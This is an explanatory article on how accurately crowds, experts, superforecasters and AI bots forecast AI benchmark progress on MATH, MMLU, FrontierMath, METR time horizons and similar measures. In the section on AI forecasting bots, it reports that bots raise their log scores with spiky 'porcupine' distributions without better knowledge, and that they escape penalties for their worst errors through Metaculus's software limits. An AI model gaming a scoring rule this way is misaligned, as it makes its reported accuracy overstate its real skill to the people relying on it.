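Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that developers had tried very few systems on MATH when the contest opened. The published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the step-by-step prompting and majority voting that later helped Minerva. Low scores from a few early attempts are weak evidence of how hard a benchmark will be for the next system. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he was speaking in hindsight.

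He also suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland agreed that he had given too little weight to such cases, noting that models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, about a year and a half after its release. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements would be found after GPT-3 drew so many researchers to language models.

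I find this explanation more convincing for MATH than the others, but it doesn't identify the right forecast.

Evans offered LAMBADA as a single example and hoped somebody would plot the history of many benchmarks, since a few striking cases can't show how often scores jump.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd, because he had expected slower progress than the crowd did and believed that his colleagues expected even slower progress. His evidence was thin, since hardly any of them had registered a forecast.

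One commenter argued that forecasters should now expect human-level AI sooner because progress had beaten all the forecasts, but Lifland thought a few data points couldn't support such a large update. An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions on AI had found weak evidence that the community expected slightly more progress than occurred. The contest's robustness result was also below its forecast.

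### June 2023

For the second deadline, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, and Metaculus users answered the same questions. The medians below are from July 2022.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results fell well inside Steinhardt's range, but in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he did. The crowd was a little more optimistic on both benchmarks, and his error was larger on MMLU than on MATH.

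Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, a month after the forecasts Steinhardt compared with theirs, and they could read his published reasoning. The MMLU result still fell far outside the distribution they predicted.

Steinhardt had said in advance that the Hypermind median was too low. Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects. A model that matched the better of the two in every area would score 6.7 points more than Chinchilla ((75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57), or 74.2%. One organisation could build such a model without any new technique by combining what two had already done, and Steinhardt gave this about a 65% chance. By October 2022, eight months before the forecast's target date, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%, above Hypermind's July median.

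On MATH, by contrast, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had beaten him, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind's poor performance in 2023 was therefore due to MMLU.

Participants suggested several reasons for the error. One thought that Hypermind's users were less informed than those elsewhere, and that the site encouraged low forecasts by displaying the current record next to the question. The same person asked whether the crowd curve still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. If it did, part of the error came from old forecasts rather than from what people believed in August 2022.

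That participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter would have preferred that the forecast include such knowledge, since it would have been more accurate. A third replied that employees and early testers have a duty to keep such information secret. Some people at OpenAI and some of its testers knew part of what the crowd was uncertain about before the deadline.

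On Metaculus' MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the last crowd median before resolution was 86.61%, with a middle half from 85.59% to 87.92%. The median was almost exactly right, but OpenAI had published GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023, so by the end forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat it by June. The crowd's baseline score of +49.4 is more informative than this late forecast because it averages over the question's lifetime.

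Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest, with Hypermind last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later supported his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. It reported that the experts had given the MATH and MMLU outcomes probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%.

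The rest of the ranking is less certain because it depends on two results, and a delay to GPT-4 could have changed both. The tournament also hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts for 2024 against what Metaculus users expected in August 2023. This meant Metaculus was being ranked while its users' expectations also served as the standard of comparison.

He did revise his view of experts. The year before, he had thought they were worse forecasters than the crowd, but he had based that on remarks in hallway conversations. When experts gave formal numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the generalists.

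### June 2024 and June 2025

Steinhardt and Hypermind don't appear to have published official results for the last two deadlines. Metaculus closed its MATH questions on 29 June 2025 and lists them as waiting to be resolved. Published scores still set a minimum for each outcome, because the record score can't go down.

In May 2024 Google reported 91.1% on MATH for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics, which generated 256 solutions to each problem and selected one. Barnett's older Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, which gives a minimum for that year. Developers have also reported 97.3% on MATH-500, which uses only 500 of the test's problems.

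| MATH record by the end of | Hypermind crowd, 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 91.1% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The crowd's 2021 forecasts were too low by about 49 percentage points for 2023, at least 60 for 2024 and at least 43 for 2025. The 2025 gap is smaller mainly because scores can't exceed 100%. Even the top of the crowd's range for 2025, about 60%, was about 35 points too low. Models reached 80% by the spring of 2024, a score Steinhardt had found hard to imagine by 2028.

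Metaculus users did far better than the 2021 crowd but, unlike that crowd, they had seen Minerva's result. Their median was 4 points too high for 2023, then at least 8 points too low for 2024 and at least 7 too low for 2025. These gaps are more serious than they look because they are near the top of the scale, where a score of 88% leaves 12% of the problems unsolved and 94.8% leaves 5.2%, less than half as many.

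Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%, so a result of 91.1% would be well above his median but below his 95th percentile. By August 2023, the Metaculus median for that date had risen to 88.9%, with about a 15% chance of a score above 95%. Linear interpolation between those two points puts 91.1% at roughly the 63rd percentile, which would not be surprising if the forecast were calibrated.

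On MMLU, the Metaculus median forecasts from July 2022 were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and OpenAI reported 92.3% for its o1 model in September 2024. Both medians were close to these published scores, although the official outcomes may be somewhat higher. The record was 67.5% when people made these forecasts, so predicting 93% within three years was bold, and Steinhardt had marked that forecast with an exclamation point.

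## Have later forecasts of AI benchmarks been better?

Some later forecasts were far more accurate than those of the 2021 Hypermind crowd, while others were overtaken within weeks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI capabilities, and the institute published the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

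| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages.

A continuous forecast gives no probability to a single exact score, so the figures for the three benchmarks must refer to ranges. The most natural reading is that they give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the experts' forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Linear interpolation between those points puts about 17% of the probability above 91.1%, the score Google reported in May 2024. That is fairly close to the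 published 21.4%, though it doesn't prove the reading right. If it is right, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts' average was well below that and the superforecasters' was lower still, but four closely related questions are a small sample.

The superforecasters did poorly on MATH partly because their information was out of date. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just reached. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, around October. Steinhardt thought some of them might have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts might have heard about Minerva sooner.

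The final forecasts still looked low a year later. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 result on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the result on MMLU would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU. The experts did better because they expected higher scores, not because they allowed for more uncertainty. The gap between their median and 95th percentile was smaller than the superforecasters' gap.

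Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the other group. Both groups had expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

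This is weaker evidence for using simple algorithms to forecast AI benchmarks than it seems. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a forecast in late 2022 that the MATH score would stay at 50.3% would have been at least 40 points too low for 2024.

### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited the 421 respondents mostly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

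The survey's headline forecast is the median of the respondents' medians. Respondents could also add an 80% credible interval, and the last column gives the share of those intervals that contained the actual result.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
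| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software issues in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a standard set by human experts. The starting scores include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open.

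The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, where respondents underestimated the score by 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents argued that the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from the trend in its scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. The question's rules required respondents to forecast what companies would disclose as well as what models could do, as the second group did.

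Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores, already at 72%, would soon reach the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%. Epoch AI found this reasonable even in hindsight. It was unsure why scores stopped near 81%, since the models it had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

People who answered later had a large advantage. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3's release was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median forecast made afterwards was around 10% above it. The advantage also appears in the leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 but 41st among all 413 who were ranked.

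### Were the intervals wide enough?

Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the share expected of 80% intervals. For the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained the result. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

The 81% is much weaker evidence of calibration than 684 separate tests would be, because there were only five outcomes. When a result lands near the middle of everyone's guesses, most intervals will contain it even if they are too narrow. On FrontierMath, almost a quarter of the intervals didn't contain the result, even though the median forecast missed by less than one point. Forecasters who disagreed with the median were often too sure of their own figure.

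Only 36% to 39% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful forecasters than the rest. All the respondents had also chosen to take part in a survey about rapid AI progress. If the survey attracted people who expected fast progress, their forecasts would look accurate in a year when progress was fast.

The OSWorld coverage is also uncertain because Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Its detailed discussion still uses the old number, and the 85.8% figure may also be based on it. If the correct coverage were 70%, the pooled figure would fall to about 78%.

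AI Digest closed a new round of forecasts, for the end of 2026, on 25 January 2026.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has done much worse. In late 2025, it forecast the highest accuracy that AI models would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, matching the median forecast for 2030.

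A reader pointed out that these numbers were based on few problems. The hard set had 15, so each was worth almost 7 points. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. If its chance of solving each problem had been exactly one in three, luck alone would have given its score a standard deviation of about 12 points. The jump is therefore less informative about ability, but the question asked for the highest score, which a lucky run can raise, so a forecaster should have widened the upper tail.

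In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compares its forecasts with later results. He puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. He had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public.

On FrontierMath he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was also higher than most. The record was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He made his forecast after joining the panel in August 2025, so he had at least seven months more information than AI Digest's respondents, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%.

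The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the start of that period, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes below the experts' median, with almost eight months of the year left.

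Todd had predicted about 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October he thought that was on track. METR's next update came on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from its 8 May level to about 14 hours by the end of December. This estimate is rough because METR's best-known figure uses a 50% success rate, which produces much longer horizons, and the 80% horizon may not grow at the same pace.

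### When the measure moves

METR also added much longer tasks to its test set for the November update, so the 2026 question will end on a different set of tasks from the one it began with. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Even with fixed tasks, a tenfold increase in human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Other things being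 equal, a forecaster who extrapolated from growth over the easier stretch would have expected too much growth afterwards, whereas the panel expected too little.

Several AI Digest questions had similar problems:

- OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since updated 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of tasks depend on live data from the web.
- The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's tests determined the final result, and its best score for o3 was 18.7%.
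- The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.

These shifts add uncertainty unrelated to AI progress. On FrontierMath, the change of tester made a difference of about 5 points, more than seven times the median forecast's error, so some of that near-perfect match was luck. Some respondents also made the avoidable mistake of forecasting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its seven problems.

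### Metaculus' wider record

Metaculus has the longest record on numeric AI questions, but its best summary of that record dates from 2023. That analysis compared the site's two aggregate forecasts on 88 resolved questions, using 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. The Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 on these questions, while a flat forecast would have had a CRPS of 0.172. Metaculus resampled the questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the difference.

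The crowd's score was thus 44% better than the flat forecast's. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd's average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.207, only 17% better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But a flat forecast over a wide range is easy to beat when most of the range is obviously implausible. The questions also covered funding, laws and hardware, and good scores on those could hide a bias on benchmarks.

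Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found such a bias in forecasts of benchmark scores, which were too low. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had commissioned 111 questions, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Across all 69, the results were spread over the forecast distributions about as evenly as they should be, because overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers cancelled out the underestimates of benchmark scores.

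Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then, but he expected forecasters to learn from this. Some of the overestimates had special causes, such as the rise in graphics card prices after the pandemic. He didn't think papers appearing just before a deadline had caused the largest errors.

The AI questions had an average log score of 0.70 when they closed, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast scores 0. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site. He said scores averaged over each question's lifetime would be more informative, but he expected them to show the same general picture.

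### AI systems as forecasters

In Metaculus' bot tournament of early 2026, the ten best bots, all built on language models, competed as a team against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bot team won by an average of 3.47 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple choice. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 23.2 points on numeric questions.

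The lead of 3.47 could easily be chance. Metaculus gave no confidence interval for the numeric questions because there were only 27 of them and the scores were far from normally distributed. The improvement since 2025 is more convincing because the bots' overall deficit also fell, from 20.03 to 1.25. It was 0.26 in the following tournament (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Bots have some advantages on numeric questions that have little to do with foresight. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. This "porcupine distribution" of spikes earns a higher log score without any better knowledge of the answer. A person using sliders can't practically draw one. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it notices the problem. Its software also rejects forecasts with almost no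 probability inside the question's range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst errors.

The questions covered topics such as petrol prices and car deliveries, with answers due within months. The results show that AI systems can now produce competitive distributions, but they provide little evidence about whether those systems would have foreseen a sudden jump on a benchmark.

### Horizon, participants and incentives

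AI Digest's one-year forecasts were better than the tournament forecasts made two years ahead, but the expert panel missed with a horizon of about a year on LiveCodeBench Pro and eight months on METR's measure. Prieto compared horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years and found no relation between log scores and the time from a question's close to its answer. What forecasters knew at the time seems to matter more than the length of the horizon. Minerva and o3, for example, each made forecasts from a few weeks earlier look out of date.

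The participants also differed in how soon they expected advanced AI. The median AI Digest respondent expected human-level machines by 2030. The panel's median expert gave 2050 for a somewhat different milestone, assuming it comes this century. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected faster progress did not forecast benchmarks better. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly higher than the others, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39).

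The tournament Prieto studied offered prizes, yet its scores were lower than the site's average, so money doesn't explain the pattern either. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, answered by selected forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.77 on its 11 resolved numeric questions. Because the questions were different, the comparison is only weak evidence that choosing forecasters carefully helps more than paying them. Effort may matter too, since Todd described his own entries for the panel as rushed.

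The choice of benchmark probably accounts for some of the difference. The worst misses were on benchmarks where scores started near zero: MATH stood at 6.9% in 2021, FrontierMath at 2% before o3, and the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems at about 7%. Todd came to think he had misjudged such cases by measuring progress in percentage points. On a benchmark that models have barely begun to solve, he now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. He had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade, but it didn't.
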